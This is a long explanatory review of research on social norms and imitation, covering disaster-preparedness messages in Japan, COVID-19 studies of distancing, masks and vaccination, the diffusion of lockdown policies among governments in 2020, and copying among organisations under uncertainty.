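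Among the Americans, the message increased reading regardless of their attitude to preparing. Among the Japanese participants, Ozaki estimated that it made those with unfavourable attitudes 16% less likely to read the leaflet and those with favourable attitudes 14% more likely. The reduction is uncertain, because the message had no statistically significant effect in either half when he split the Japanese sample in two by attitude. The picture also contained several excuses that sceptics could use, which an ordinary campaign message wouldn't.

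A larger experiment, with 518 Japanese adults, used real survey figures and offered leaflets on six kinds of preparation. For five of the six kinds, the share of people who had prepared ranged from 17.9 per cent, who had prepared for being stranded away from home, to 75 per cent, who had stored food and water. For the sixth, choosing an evacuation site, Ozaki used six figures ranging from 10.5 to 75.3 per cent.

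The lowest figures did not put people off most, as they should have if low figures make it seem normal not to prepare. Ozaki found a boomerang effect at only two of the 11 figures, 40.6 per cent for securing furniture and 66.4 per cent for choosing an evacuation site, and in both cases only among people with unfavourable attitudes. Chance alone would produce at least one such result in 11 tests roughly four times in ten. But few participants saw each of the six evacuation figures, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Across the five other kinds of preparation, seeing a figure made no clear difference to how much people read.

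An earlier report to KAKEN, Japan's research grant database, also left open whether the boomerang effect existed. About a fifth of the participants recruited online were bots or otherwise unreliable, which left too few people to tell.

The evidence that low figures discourage preparation is therefore thin, and it is unclear whom they would discourage. In San Marcos, the low users who raised their consumption had been doing what the researchers wanted, whereas Ozaki's results concern people who already had little interest in preparing. A smiling face might reassure the first group but would make no sense to the second.

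### Alternatives to a low figure

Officials could add a statement of approval, as in San Marcos. For the hazard maps, they could use a figure from Fujimi's slide, which reported that 91 per cent of people wanted to look at one. "Nine in ten people want to see their hazard map" is as true as "more than half never have", but it doesn't tell people who haven't looked that they are in the majority. Statements of approval may add little, though. Ozaki argues that campaigns and school lessons have already persuaded most Japanese people that they ought to prepare, and the American messages about what neighbours thought didn't reliably raise people's intentions to buy insurance or water barriers.

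Another option is to report a rising trend. Psychologists call this a dynamic norm, meaning information about how behaviour is changing rather than how common it is now. The idea is that people will join something that is becoming popular even if most don't yet do it. *Shifting norms, static behaviour* explains that reporting only the current size of a minority may have the opposite effect. *The effect of dynamic and static norm messages on physical activity behaviours* describes an experiment by Sparkman and Walton on people queuing at a café. Those who read that fewer people were eating meat were more likely to order a meatless lunch than those who read about current meat eating or a control message.

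Hiroshima could report an upward trend. According to a 2019 presentation by the economist Fumio Otake, the share of residents who had checked their evacuation site or route rose from 13.2 per cent in 2014 to 57.2 per cent in 2018. But ordering lunch is very different from preparing for a landslide, and nobody seems to have tested a message like this on disaster preparation. Checking a route is also much easier than evacuating. In the heavy rain of July 2018, when 114 people in the prefecture died or went missing, 0.74 per cent of residents evacuated.

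Officials could also cite a smaller group in which most people have prepared, such as one apartment block or the parents at one school. Readers would have to belong to the group, and the figure would have to be true. Even then the benefit is doubtful. At the Petrified Forest, visitors who read that the vast majority had left the wood alone stole about as much as those who read a simple request to leave it alone. Ozaki's result for the 66.4 per cent figure, if it is real, means that citing a majority can also backfire.

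The simplest alternative is to leave the figure out. Leaving it out would make little difference, since figures about other people had no clear overall effect in Ozaki's largest experiment or in the flood game. The message could instead give something more useful, such as the risk to the reader's own home. In the Colorado letters, people reacted more clearly to that risk than to their neighbours' rating.

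### When the low figure is true

An agency can leave a low preparedness figure out of its leaflets and posters and still publish its survey in full. Legislators deciding whether to pay for shelters need to know how many households could manage without help, and journalists will report what they are told.

The true figure is also often less clear than campaigners assume. Ozaki used six figures for the share of people who had chosen an evacuation site, all from existing surveys of the same country, and they ranged from about one in ten to three in four. Much of that range is presumably due to how the surveys worded the question. An agency that picks the lowest figure because it sounds most urgent is no more candid than one that picks the highest. Similarly, the Petrified Forest's figure of 14 tons of wood taken a year was accurate, but fewer than 5 per cent of visitors took any.

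People may also prepare more when they learn that few others have. Homeowners in Dickinson and colleagues' wildfire experiment seemed to rely on their neighbours' clearing, so learning that few had cleared their land might have prompted some to start. Similarly, a household that expects to borrow water from its neighbours might store its own after learning that they have none.

The effect of such a message also depends on what people believed beforehand. Someone who thinks that 20 per cent of people have looked at a hazard map, and hears that 45 per cent have, learns that it is more common than she thought. Most players in the flood game underestimated other people in the same way. An agency could ask a few hundred residents to guess the figure before deciding whether to print it.

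Ozaki questions whether officials should use such messages yet. He cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's condition that a nudge must benefit the person it is aimed at, and doubts that a message which might put some people off preparing meets it. This objection is strongest for people who have prepared least, because they have the most to lose if the message discourages them. It is weaker when the message explains what a low figure means in practice, for example that only one household in five on the street has stored water, so nobody should count on borrowing any.

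## What people saw others do during COVID-19

People sometimes underestimate how many others support a precaution. For *Correcting Misperceptions about Support for Social Distancing to Combat COVID-19*, Allen, Mahumane and colleagues (2024) telephoned households in central Mozambique in July and August 2020 and asked whether they supported social distancing to slow the virus. About 98 per cent said yes, but on average they guessed that only 69 per cent of households in their community did. If people take their lead from others, correcting this guess should have made them more careful.

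Researchers had an unusual chance to test this during the pandemic, because for months people everywhere had to decide whether to stay apart, wear a mask and, later, accept a vaccine. Some researchers surveyed people once, some followed the same people for two years, and some ran randomised trials, one with nearly half a million participants.

### Distancing and close friends

In the spring of 2020, Tunçgenç, El Zein and colleagues surveyed 6,675 people in 115 countries for *Social influence matters* (2021). Participants named the people they had chatted to in the past week and picked out a close circle they would turn to for comfort or advice, typically about four people. On a slider from "not at all" to "more than advised", they rated how closely they, their close circle, their country and the world followed the local advice on distancing. They were also asked how wrong they and each of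 these groups thought it was to ignore the advice.

The best predictor of people's own distancing was how much they thought their close circle distanced. Each standard deviation increase in the circle's perceived distancing was associated with a 0.38 standard deviation increase in people's own, after allowing for age, gender, education and how strict the country's rules were. The corresponding increase for people's own belief that ignoring the advice was wrong was 0.31. Fellow citizens' distancing predicted people's own only among those who felt completely at one with their country. In a separate analysis, the corresponding increase for the close circle's approval of distancing was only 0.05.

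These numbers describe perceptions, and each participant rated themselves and their friends on the same scale moments apart. Someone who tends to give high ratings would do so for both. People may also have projected their own behaviour onto others, as players in the flood game seemed to. They are more likely to do this with friends than with strangers abroad, so projection could produce the same pattern as influence, with a strong link to the close circle and almost none to the world. Tunçgenç and colleagues accept that projection may play a part, but think real influence more likely because other studies also link norms to precautions. Those studies support this view only if they don't have the same problem. Most participants were also educated young women, many recruited through universities and social media.

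### Masks on the street

Researchers can avoid self-reports by watching people. For *The role of conformity in mask-wearing during COVID-19*, Woodcock and Schultz (2021) had research assistants pick passers-by at random from live webcams at seven places in the United States, Britain and Ireland in September 2020. Of 1,140 people, 51 per cent wore a mask over their nose and mouth. Among the 342 who were with one other person, 83 per cent matched their companion. In about half of these matches both people wore masks, and in the other half neither did.

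Location alone can make companions match, because mask wearing ranged from 90 per cent in New York's Little Italy to under 20 per cent in Dublin, where the rules didn't require masks outdoors. If half of people wore masks at every site and companions chose independently, 50 per cent of pairs would match. If instead half the pairs were in a place where 90 per cent wore masks and half in a place where 20 per cent did, 82 per cent of the first half would match (0.9² + 0.1²) and 68 per cent of the second (0.8² + 0.2²), an average of 75 per cent. The other sites were in between, so location probably explains much of the matching but not all of it. Couples and friends also tend to hold similar views, and one may carry a spare mask for the other.

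Woodcock and Schultz recognise both conformity and shared tastes as explanations. As evidence for conformity, they point out that people walking alone also resembled the strangers around them. On average, 33 per cent of the people near a lone mask wearer wore masks, compared with 19 per cent of those near someone without one. Shared tastes can't explain this, because strangers haven't chosen each other's company, but differences between locations could, because the comparison combined all seven sites.

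### Following the same people for two years

Heiman, Claessens and colleagues (2023), in *Descriptive norms caused increases in mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 915 American adults up to 18 times between September 2020 and October 2022. Participants reported how often they wore a mask when close to people outside their household. In 11 of the surveys, the researchers also measured the descriptive norm by asking participants what proportion of people in their area wore masks indoors. In the same surveys, they measured the injunctive norm by asking how often participants saw people they respected wearing masks and how strongly their area encouraged mask wearing.

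Their analysis compares each person with that person's own average, testing whether people who noticed more local mask wearing than usual in one survey wore a mask more than usual by the next. Lasting differences between people, such as living in a cautious town, can't produce an association of this kind. When perceived local mask wearing was one point higher on a seven-point scale, a person's own mask wearing was 0.12 points higher on a five-point scale in the next survey (interval 0.06 to 0.18). The figure for the injunctive norm was zero. When the researchers let the effect vary over time, the descriptive norm clearly predicted later mask wearing in three of the nine gaps between surveys, all starting in late 2020 or 2021.

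This is stronger evidence than a single survey, but "caused" in the title is too strong. Both perceived norms and mask wearing fell when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, relaxed its advice on masks, and rose when it tightened that advice. The analysis controlled for people's beliefs about masks, their politics and their demographics, but not for local infections or mask rules. Neighbours may therefore have been responding to the same outbreak at different speeds, rather than to each other.

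The results suggest that something of this kind was happening. People who wore a mask more than usual later reported more mask wearing in their area. One person's mask can't have changed what a whole area did, so this link must come from projection, from mask wearers noticing other masks, or from a shared cause such as a new rule. Any of these could also have produced part of the link in the other direction. However, someone who puts on a mask after seeing everyone in a shop wearing one responds within seconds, and the analysis could easily have missed such a quick effect because the surveys were between one and about four months apart. Many participants also dropped out, and only 347 completed the last survey.

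### Telling people the true figure

Randomised trials can rule out both projection and shared causes. In the largest, *Providing normative information increases intentions to accept a COVID-19 vaccine* (2023), Moehring, Collis and colleagues recruited 484,239 people in 23 countries through Facebook between October 2020 and March 2021. They told participants how people in their country had answered an earlier survey question about whether they would take a vaccine. Some participants saw this before answering a question about their own intentions, while a control group saw it afterwards. One version of the message gave the percentage who had answered "yes". Another gave the larger percentage who had answered "yes" or "don't know", and described them as people who "may" take a vaccine.

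The first version raised vaccination intentions by 0.033 points on a five-point scale and the second by 0.039, about 1 per cent of the scale's range. Between one and two more people in every hundred said they would at least probably get vaccinated. The effect was largest among people who had earlier answered "don't know". These effects are small, but average intentions in these countries rose by only 0.11 points between November 2020 and January 2021, a period of heavy news coverage of vaccines.

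The message also raised people's estimates of how many others would accept a vaccine. If it worked by correcting mistakes, people who had underestimated acceptance should have responded most. They did respond, and more than people who had overestimated it, but the difference could be due to chance. A boomerang effect should appear among people who had overestimated, because they learnt that vaccination was less popular than they thought. Their intentions didn't fall, and the trial was large enough to rule out a big drop.

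Information about masks and distancing had less effect. The evidence that it raised intentions to wear a mask was mixed, and there was no clear sign that it affected distancing. Results from a smaller set of experiments on vaccines were also discouraging. Carey, Keirns and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal effects from injunctive norm and contentiousness treatments on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, gave about 8,000 people in Britain, Canada and New Hampshire accurate information about public opinion on vaccination, and it hardly changed their intentions to get vaccinated.

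To see what a change in intentions might be worth, Moehring and colleagues questioned 1,350 Americans twice, about six weeks apart. The results imply that moving from "unsure" to "probably" goes with a 23-point higher chance of later reporting a vaccination, and moving from "probably" to "definitely" with a further 17 points. The more effective message moved 1.6 people in a hundred past the first step and 1.9 past the second:

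1.6 × 0.23 + 1.9 × 0.17 ≈ 0.7

That is about seven extra vaccinations for every thousand people who read the message. This assumes, probably optimistically, that people the message has just persuaded follow through as often as people who reached the same answer on their own.

### What people did after being told

When Allen and colleagues asked people in Mozambique whether they followed the government's advice on distancing, 95 per cent said they did. To try to measure actual behaviour, the researchers also asked about particular actions, and asked neighbours and community leaders whether the person had come close to others or shaken hands. They counted people as distancing only if they reported more distancing actions than the typical respondent and nobody who knew them contradicted this, and 8 per cent met both conditions. The test was strict, since by design at most half the sample could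 meet the first condition, but it was much harder to pass by giving a polite answer.

The researchers then phoned a random 30 per cent of the 2,117 households and told them how many people in their community supported distancing, which was nine or ten out of ten in every community. Of those who got this message, 53 per cent had underestimated the figure and the rest had guessed correctly. About six weeks later, the share who were distancing was 0.4 percentage points higher than in the group that got no message, with a margin of error of nearly three points either way. This rules out the average rise of 5.2 points that 71 experts had forecast. Telling people that a named community leader supported distancing didn't help either.

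The average may hide opposite reactions. In Chimoio, the district with the most recorded infections, the message raised distancing by 9.2 points, while in the other six districts the estimates were negative. Allen and colleagues explain this with a model of two opposing effects. People who learn that their neighbours are careful may feel safer and make less effort, as homeowners in Colorado seemed to when their neighbours had cleared their land. But if people learn that nearly everyone supports distancing while others are still falling ill, they may conclude that the disease spreads more easily than they had thought, and distance more. The second effect should outweigh the first where infections are high. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison before the trial, but they report that the pattern holds when they leave Chimoio out.

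In *A national nudge study of differently framed messages*, Alhajji, Alzeer and colleagues (2023) tracked appointments in Saudi Arabia's national vaccine registry. Their trial covered people who had registered for a vaccine on a government health app but hadn't had one. In September 2021 they sent five groups different notifications, each with a booking link, and sent a sixth group nothing.

| Notification | People counted | Booked within five days |
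|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 15.5% |
| Book within 48 hours to finish the steps | 1,149 | 17.0% |
| Don't be a victim of the new variant | 1,163 | 18.4% |
| Most COVID patients in intensive care are unvaccinated | 1,100 | 19.0% |
| Take pride in keeping the kingdom a global leader | 1,041 | 19.1% |
| You are among the few who registered but haven't been vaccinated | 1,094 | 21.0% |

The last message, which resembles the successful British letter to late taxpayers, did best. The 5.5-point gap between it and no message overstates the norm's effect, because any notification reminded people and gave them a link. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers counted only people whose phones had received the message, a little over half of each group sent one, but counted everyone in the group sent nothing. That group included people who would never have received a notification, perhaps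 because they had stopped using the app, and who may well have been less likely to book anyway.

Comparing the messages with each other avoids both problems. The other four had a combined booking rate of 18.3 per cent, so the norm message was 2.7 points ahead. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 20, and more often when the message being compared is chosen because it did best of the five. The norm message also told people that the country's immunity was in their hands, which may account for some of the gap, and the figures are for bookings rather than vaccinations.

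The timing of a message may matter as much as its wording. *Evidence from a statewide vaccination RCT shows the limits of nudges* (Rabb, Swindal and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of eight text messages covering 142,428 people in Rhode Island. The messages made points such as that the vaccines were safe and effective, so the trial is evidence about messages in general more than about norms. They didn't raise vaccination. According to Brown University (2022), whose Policy Lab led the trial, the researchers mainly blamed the timing, because everyone aged 16 or over had been eligible for at least four weeks. Most people whom a reminder could persuade had presumably been vaccinated already.

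### A friend's behaviour and a printed figure

As with disaster preparation, the link was much stronger in the surveys than in the tests of messages. The two results are closer than they seem, because the survey figure of 0.38 describes the difference between people whose beliefs about their friends are one standard deviation apart, and one sentence in a questionnaire is unlikely to change anyone's beliefs that much.

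Projection probably explains some of the remaining gap. *Individual costs and community benefits*, an article on collectivism and compliance with public health measures, notes that people in both individualistic and collectivistic cultures overestimate how many others share their opinions. Projection can still occur when people underestimate how many agree with them, as they did in the Mozambican survey. Suppose 98 per cent of a town supports distancing, but supporters guess 70 per cent and opponents guess 40 per cent. Everybody underestimates support, yet people's own views still predict their guesses. In a survey of that town, people who thought distancing was more popular would be more likely to support it, even if nobody had influenced anybody.

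It is also unclear how badly people misjudged one another. In the United States in 2020, Woodcock and Schultz report, 85 per cent of adults said they wore a mask in shops all or most of the time, but only 44 per cent said that all or most people in their area did. Either people underestimated their neighbours or they exaggerated their own caution. The webcam footage suggests some exaggeration, since 74 per cent of adults said they always wore a mask outside their homes but only 59 per cent of the Americans on camera wore one properly. In Mozambique, people said they supported distancing but could see their neighbours shaking hands, so their guess of 69 per cent may have been reasonable. Being told that everyone approves of a behaviour does little to persuade people if few seem to practise it.

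This may be why the vaccine message worked better than the ones about masks and distancing. Moehring and colleagues point out that people can see for themselves whether others wear masks, so they learn little from a figure and may not believe one that contradicts what they see. Vaccination is hard to observe, so the figure gave people new information. Vaccination was also a new decision that many people were still unsure about, whereas they had been deciding about masks for months. The trial can't separate these explanations.

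If the first explanation is right, a figure would be most useful in an evacuation where people can't see each other leave, such as after dark or on scattered farms. If the second is right, it would be most useful early, before households have decided.

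## How governments copied each other's lockdowns in 2020

In early 2020 governments, like individuals, had to choose precautions without knowing what would work, and they could see daily what other governments were ordering. The spread of a policy from one government to another, which political scientists call policy diffusion, usually takes years. Shen and Vega (2025), in *Diffusion by Leadership*, mention a hospital financing reform that took 18 years to spread among rich countries as governments learnt from each other's results. In 2020, 140 countries closed their schools within a month of the first closure, and 41 countries adopted at least one restriction before they had recorded a single case.

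Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) asked in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* whether governments were copying each other. They studied 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. They recorded the day each country first applied each of five policies nationwide: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement within the country and running a public information campaign. There were 138 adoptions. About 80 per cent of the countries adopted the same four policies within two weeks in March, although they differed widely in hospital capacity, population age and how far the virus had spread.

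### What predicted a lockdown

The researchers report their results as hazard ratios. A hazard is the chance that a country which hasn't yet adopted a policy will adopt it on a given day, and the ratio is how much that chance is multiplied when some factor rises by one unit. If a country has a 5 per cent chance of closing its schools tomorrow, a ratio of 1.32 for each neighbour that has already closed its schools means that one more such neighbour raises the chance to 6.6 per cent. Five more would raise it from 5 to 20 per cent, because each one multiplies the chance by 1.32.

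| Factor | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| One more country in the same region has adopted the policy | 1.32 (95% interval 1.13 to 1.54) |
| One more point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy | 0.94 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| One more hospital bed per 1,000 people | 0.70 |
| One-unit rise in the logarithm of population density | 2.01 |
| One more COVID-19 death per 100,000 people | 0.10 (not significant at the 5% level) |

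Countries adopted a policy faster when more of their region had done so, and this was true of each of the five policies. Densely populated countries also moved faster. A country's own death toll was a poor predictor of how fast it acted. The estimate links more deaths to slower adoption, but it is too imprecise to support that conclusion. Using confirmed cases instead of deaths didn't change the main results. Sebhatu and colleagues suggest that many governments were trying to prevent an outbreak rather than reacting to one.

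The ratio for democracy is close to 1 only because it applies to a single point on the index. A country ten points higher would have acted at a little over half the rate (0.94 multiplied by itself ten times). The interval is wide, so the true figure could be anything from about a quarter of the rate to nearly the same rate.

Strong democracies also seemed to respond more to their neighbours. By a rough calculation from the published figures, each extra neighbour multiplied the daily chance by about 1.2 in a country scoring 74 on the index, and by about 1.5 in one scoring 92. Sebhatu and colleagues had instead expected democracies to be slow, because their governments have to consult legislatures, answer to courts and worry about public reaction to limits on freedom. A government constrained in these ways might find it easier to act once several neighbours have done so.

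But the same pattern could appear without any copying. If less democratic countries acted early and more democratic ones waited until some event in mid-March alarmed everybody, the more democratic countries would have acted after many of their neighbours, and would appear in the model as especially sensitive to what their neighbours did.

### Copying or a shared alarm

Governments in a region faced the same virus, followed the same news from Italy and heard the same announcements, so the reflection problem applies to them as much as to households on a street. Suppose a region has six countries whose governments ignore one another. For 20 days, each has a 1 per cent chance per day of closing its schools. Then the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a pandemic, and for the next ten days the chance is 20 per cent. Over the 30 days, a country with open schools would close them on 1.6 per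 cent of days when no neighbour had closed its schools, and on 7.5 per cent of days when at least one had. The neighbours' closures have no effect, but a country is more likely to have a neighbour with closed schools after the declaration, when its own chance of closing is also higher.

The method Sebhatu and colleagues used only partly protects against this error. It compares countries the same number of days after their first case, but first cases came on different dates, so it may compare one country on 1 March with another on 15 March. The researchers therefore tried adding a term for the WHO's declaration on 11 March, and their main results held. They left the term out of the main analysis because it was so closely related to the number of earlier adopters, which also makes it hard for any model to separate the effects of the two.

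The link was weaker when they counted earlier adopters across the whole OECD instead of the region. This counts against a purely worldwide cause such as the declaration, but a regional cause could still explain the result. The main model included each country's own deaths but not infections in bordering countries. An Austrian government that closed schools because hospitals in northern Italy were full would therefore look as if it had copied other governments.

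The Imperial College report, a British simulation study that politicians cited widely, is a less likely explanation for the early measures. It came out on 16 March, but Shen and Vega count 46 countries that cancelled public events within five days of the WHO's declaration, so those governments can hardly have been following it. The report also suggested that banning events would do relatively little to reduce deaths, yet such bans were among the most common measures. It may have mattered more to governments that were still undecided after 16 March.

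The WHO's declaration probably mattered. Shen and Vega compared three measures that the WHO had recommended (closing schools, closing workplaces and cancelling events) with two that it had advised against (restricting domestic and international travel). In the five days from 11 March, countries became significantly more likely to adopt the three recommended measures but not the other two. General alarm alone should have increased travel restrictions too, although many countries had already imposed them. The comparison also can't separate the declaration's effect from the effects of other events in those five days.

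Shen and Vega controlled for the declaration and still found that governments adopted each of the five measures faster when more countries, both in their region and worldwide, had already adopted it. Copying appears to have been especially strong for travel restrictions, which governments imposed against the WHO's advice.

Bickley, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?*, provide the best answer to the objection about shared alarm, though only for international travel. They studied when 185 countries first screened, quarantined or banned arrivals between January and October 2020. Their model measures time from 1 January for every country and compares countries on the same date, so a worldwide event can't explain the differences it finds. Stricter rules in the countries that sent a country most of its visitors went with faster adoption, with a hazard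 ratio of about 1.4, even after accounting for infections in those countries. Infections there sped up adoption too, but infections at home made no detectable difference.

Regional news and political pressure that don't show up in case numbers remain possible explanations. Travel rules are a special case because a country loses much less by shutting its borders once the countries that send most of its tourists have shut theirs. A government could follow for that reason without treating its neighbours' decisions as evidence of danger.

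Some countries may also have acted alike because they had similar pandemic plans. *The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that national plans included school closures but not border closures, so similar school closures are weaker evidence of diffusion. Unless the plans had the same trigger, they explain why governments chose a measure better than why dozens of them adopted it in the same fortnight.

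Copying probably contributed to the spread of lockdowns in March 2020. As a measure of that copying, the ratio of 1.32 is more likely too high than too low, because most of the shared causes that the main model left out would raise it.

### Which countries governments followed

Sebhatu and colleagues chose regional neighbours as the simplest measure of closeness. Mistur, Givens and Matisoff (2020), in *Contagious COVID-19 Policies*, compared several kinds of tie between countries, using daily data on distancing policies in 2020. They controlled for fixed differences between countries, such as wealth or a habit of strict government, and found that governments copied their geographic neighbours, countries with similar politics and countries that shared their language.

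The result for language is useful because copying between distant countries with a common language is harder to attribute to a shared outbreak than copying between neighbours, which share infections as well as news. It isn't conclusive, since people also travel more between countries that share a language. A common language also makes it easier to follow another country's news and read its official guidance, so governments could be responding to evidence about the danger as well as pressure to conform. For travel restrictions, Bickley and colleagues tried several definitions of a neighbour and found that the share of tourists predicted decisions best.

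In a passage quoted in Georgia Tech's *Matisoff Co-Authors Article on Why Covid-19 Policies Change*, Mistur and colleagues call the pandemic an extreme case but say that all governments probably rely on emulation when they lack good information.

For *Cyclical Europeanisation during the COVID-19 crisis*, Immonen, Ketola and Vogt interviewed experts about the first year and a half of the pandemic in the European Union. They describe three overlapping ways in which member states acted: looking after themselves, emulating one another and coordinating. A border closure could belong to any of the three, and a list of dates wouldn't show which.

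The findings differ on whether democracies moved later. Bickley and colleagues found no significant link between democracy and the speed of travel restrictions, with a ratio of 1.04. They suggest that voters object less to rules for people arriving from abroad than to rules that keep voters themselves at home. This would fit Sebhatu and colleagues' finding that democracies were slower mainly in closing schools and workplaces. But Bickley and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that democracies with competitive elections closed schools sooner. Sebhatu and colleagues compared countries that are nearly all democratic, with an average democracy score of 83, so their result is little evidence about the difference between democracies and dictatorships. It is also weak evidence about differences among democracies, because its interval almost reaches 1.

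### Tightening spread but loosening didn't

Data from the first weeks of the pandemic can only show how governments imposed restrictions, not how they lifted them. Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025), in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, followed OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022, using a daily index of how strict each country's measures were. When a country's neighbours tightened their rules, it tended to tighten its own in the following days. The researchers found no discernible effect when neighbours relaxed their rules. The pattern was stronger in countries with weaker institutions.

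In *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an article for the think tank IREF, Curini reports that a rise of one standard deviation in neighbours' strictness went with about twice as large an increase in a country's own strictness as a rise of one standard deviation in its deaths per million. Restrictions spread from the nearest countries, not from those that had contained the virus best, which Curini takes as a sign that governments were emulating their neighbours rather than learning from them. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because in the first weeks nobody knew which countries would do best, and a nearby country's decision may have been better evidence of the risk at home than a distant country's success.

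Curini offers three reasons why loosening didn't spread. Emergency committees and prominent experts gained influence from the restrictions and had an interest in keeping them. Governments and the public overestimated the risk of lifting measures and underestimated the harm of keeping them, most clearly with school closures. Leaders who had defended tough rules feared looking inconsistent if they dropped them.

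A shared outbreak could also produce some of the asymmetry. A new wave of infections often hits neighbouring countries within days of each other, and governments respond by tightening quickly. Waves end more gradually, so governments can relax at different times. Neighbours would then tighten at about the same time but loosen at different times, even if none of them watched the others. Curini and colleagues controlled for infections and deaths at home, which removes part of this problem, but a government may tighten because it expects a wave from next door, before its own figures rise.

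Curini uses the 2020–21 ski season to illustrate the difference institutions make. Switzerland reopened its resorts, trusting that it could cope if infections surged, while Italy kept its resorts closed because it feared that it couldn't. Bickley and colleagues found something similar for travel restrictions. More globalised countries generally restricted travel sooner, but those with effective governments were slower to do so.

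This seems to conflict with the finding that strong democracies were more sensitive to their neighbours, since strong democracies usually have strong institutions too. But Sebhatu and colleagues looked at when a country first adopted each policy, during ten weeks in which every government was new to the problem. Curini and colleagues looked at changes in strictness over more than two years. Later in that period, a capable government could rely on its own testing and hospital data. Capable governments may therefore have copied others in March 2020 and stopped later, although neither study tested this.

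### Sweden and the fear of blame

*Follow-my-leader* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020), a chapter for general readers, contrasts Sweden with its neighbour Finland. Finland closed schools and quarantined its capital. Sweden was reluctant to ban movement within the country or to close all its schools and workplaces, and commentators abroad called its approach an experiment.

One country holding out is consistent with the evidence that governments follow their neighbours. In the earlier example, five neighbours raised the daily chance of closing schools to 20 per cent. At that rate, about one country in ten would still not have acted after ten days (0.8 to the power of 10). Sweden shows that a government could see nearly every comparable country lock down and still decide against it.

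The evidence of copying doesn't show which governments were right. Sebhatu and colleagues said they couldn't judge the best time for any country to act, and wrote in 2020 that nobody yet knew which restrictions had been effective. Copying brings lockdown dates closer together, but the same date can fall at very different stages of two countries' outbreaks. Suppose infections double every three days, and one country locks down when it has 1,000 cases. A neighbour whose outbreak is two weeks behind copies it the same day, with about 39 cases. The neighbour has a much better chance of stopping the virus early, but its schools and workplaces also close two weeks earlier in its outbreak, and its people may tire of the rules before the worst arrives. If the neighbour's outbreak is two weeks ahead instead, it already has about 25,000 cases, and waiting for the other country to go first was a serious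 mistake.

A country that locks down alone may import infections from its neighbours, so the measure works better if they lock down too. A government would therefore have a reason to follow its neighbours even if it was certain about the danger and indifferent to criticism.

Governments did have reason to fear criticism, however. Sebhatu and colleagues quote the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who wrote that when one country adopts a measure, others feel pressure to do the same "under fear of being accused of negligence". A government that closes too early along with everyone else can say that it did what any responsible country would have done, but one that stays open while its neighbours close will be blamed for its deaths, and journalists can point to what the neighbours did.

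Fear of blame would explain several of the findings. Governments would copy tightening more than loosening, because a country that lags behind its neighbours looks careless when they are imposing rules but cautious when they are lifting them. They would restrict travel against WHO advice because they would rather fail by acting than by doing nothing, as Shen and Vega also suggest. Leaders who face free media and elections would take more notice of comparisons with other countries.

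None of these studies measured fear of blame, though, and uncertainty about the danger could account for much of the same behaviour. A government that doesn't know how deadly a virus is might sensibly treat its neighbours' lockdowns as evidence and still distrust their reopening, since relaxing too soon could do far more harm than waiting another week. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing decisions that the press covered heavily with technical ones that few voters noticed, such as laboratory testing rules. Governments that wanted information would copy both kinds, while those that mainly feared blame would copy the visible decisions much more.

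## How organisations copy each other under uncertainty

Companies, hospitals and universities also have to make decisions when nobody knows what works. In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that this uncertainty is one reason organisations in the same field become so alike. They called the process institutional isomorphism and attributed it to coercion, professional norms and imitation.

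Coercion comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a government that orders factories to fit filters. Professional norms spread through managers who took the same degrees and read the same journals, and who therefore tend to choose the same solutions wherever they work. Imitation, which DiMaggio and Powell called mimetic isomorphism, should be strongest when managers don't know which methods work or can't agree on their goals. They then copy organisations that seem more successful or more respectable. One of DiMaggio and Powell's examples is the Japanese government of the late nineteenth century, which sent officials to study the police in France and the navy in Britain.

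These pressures are hard to tell apart from outside. If every hospital in a region buys a backup generator in the same year, the insurers may have insisted on it, the engineers may all have gone to the same conference, or the hospitals may have copied whichever one bought first. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this research, notes that many researchers reversed the original argument, treating similarity as the reason practices spread rather than as a possible result. Similarity between organisations does not prove copying, because they may have responded separately to the same conditions.

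### Copying the many, the admired and the successful

Haunschild and Miner (1997) distinguished three ways of copying in *Modes of interorganizational imitation*. In frequency imitation, an organisation does what most others do. In trait imitation, it copies organisations with certain features, such as size or past success. In outcome imitation, it copies what seems to have worked for others and avoids what seems to have failed.

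They tested this on 539 company takeovers between 1988 and 1993, looking at which investment bank the buyer hired to advise it. A buyer usually pays a premium over the target's market price, and a low premium is generally a good result for the buyer. Suppose one bank has advised on the most deals, another has advised the largest companies, and the clients of a third have paid the lowest premiums. Hiring the first is consistent with frequency imitation, the second with trait imitation and the third with outcome imitation.

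All three kinds of copying occurred independently, but Haunschild and Miner report that only very conspicuous outcomes influenced buyers. Uncertainty made buyers more likely to choose a bank because many others had, while its effect on the other two kinds of copying was mixed. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997), buyers sometimes hired banks whose clients had paid high premiums. Haunschild attributed this to the banks being well known and successful.

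Haunschild (1993), in *Interorganizational Imitation*, studied takeovers by 327 firms from 1981 to 1990 and argued that managers who sit on other companies' boards see those companies make acquisitions and then imitate them. Directors also tend to join the boards of companies like their own, so shared circumstances could explain part of any link between board ties and acquisitions. According to Penn State, research by Misangyi and Gupta on about half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, found that firms tended to imitate competitors with charismatic chief executives but not those with narcissistic ones.

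Copying what worked is especially difficult when the decision is about protection. Suppose half the firms on a flood plain pay to move their computers upstairs, and the chance of flooding is 1 per cent each year. There is a 90 per cent chance that no flood comes in ten years (0.99 to the power of 10), in which case the firms that did nothing will look better run because they saved the money. Managers who can't learn from outcomes have to copy most firms or leading firms. Early on, most firms have done nothing, so frequency imitation favours waiting. One prominent firm can change that only if others copy it for its size or reputation.

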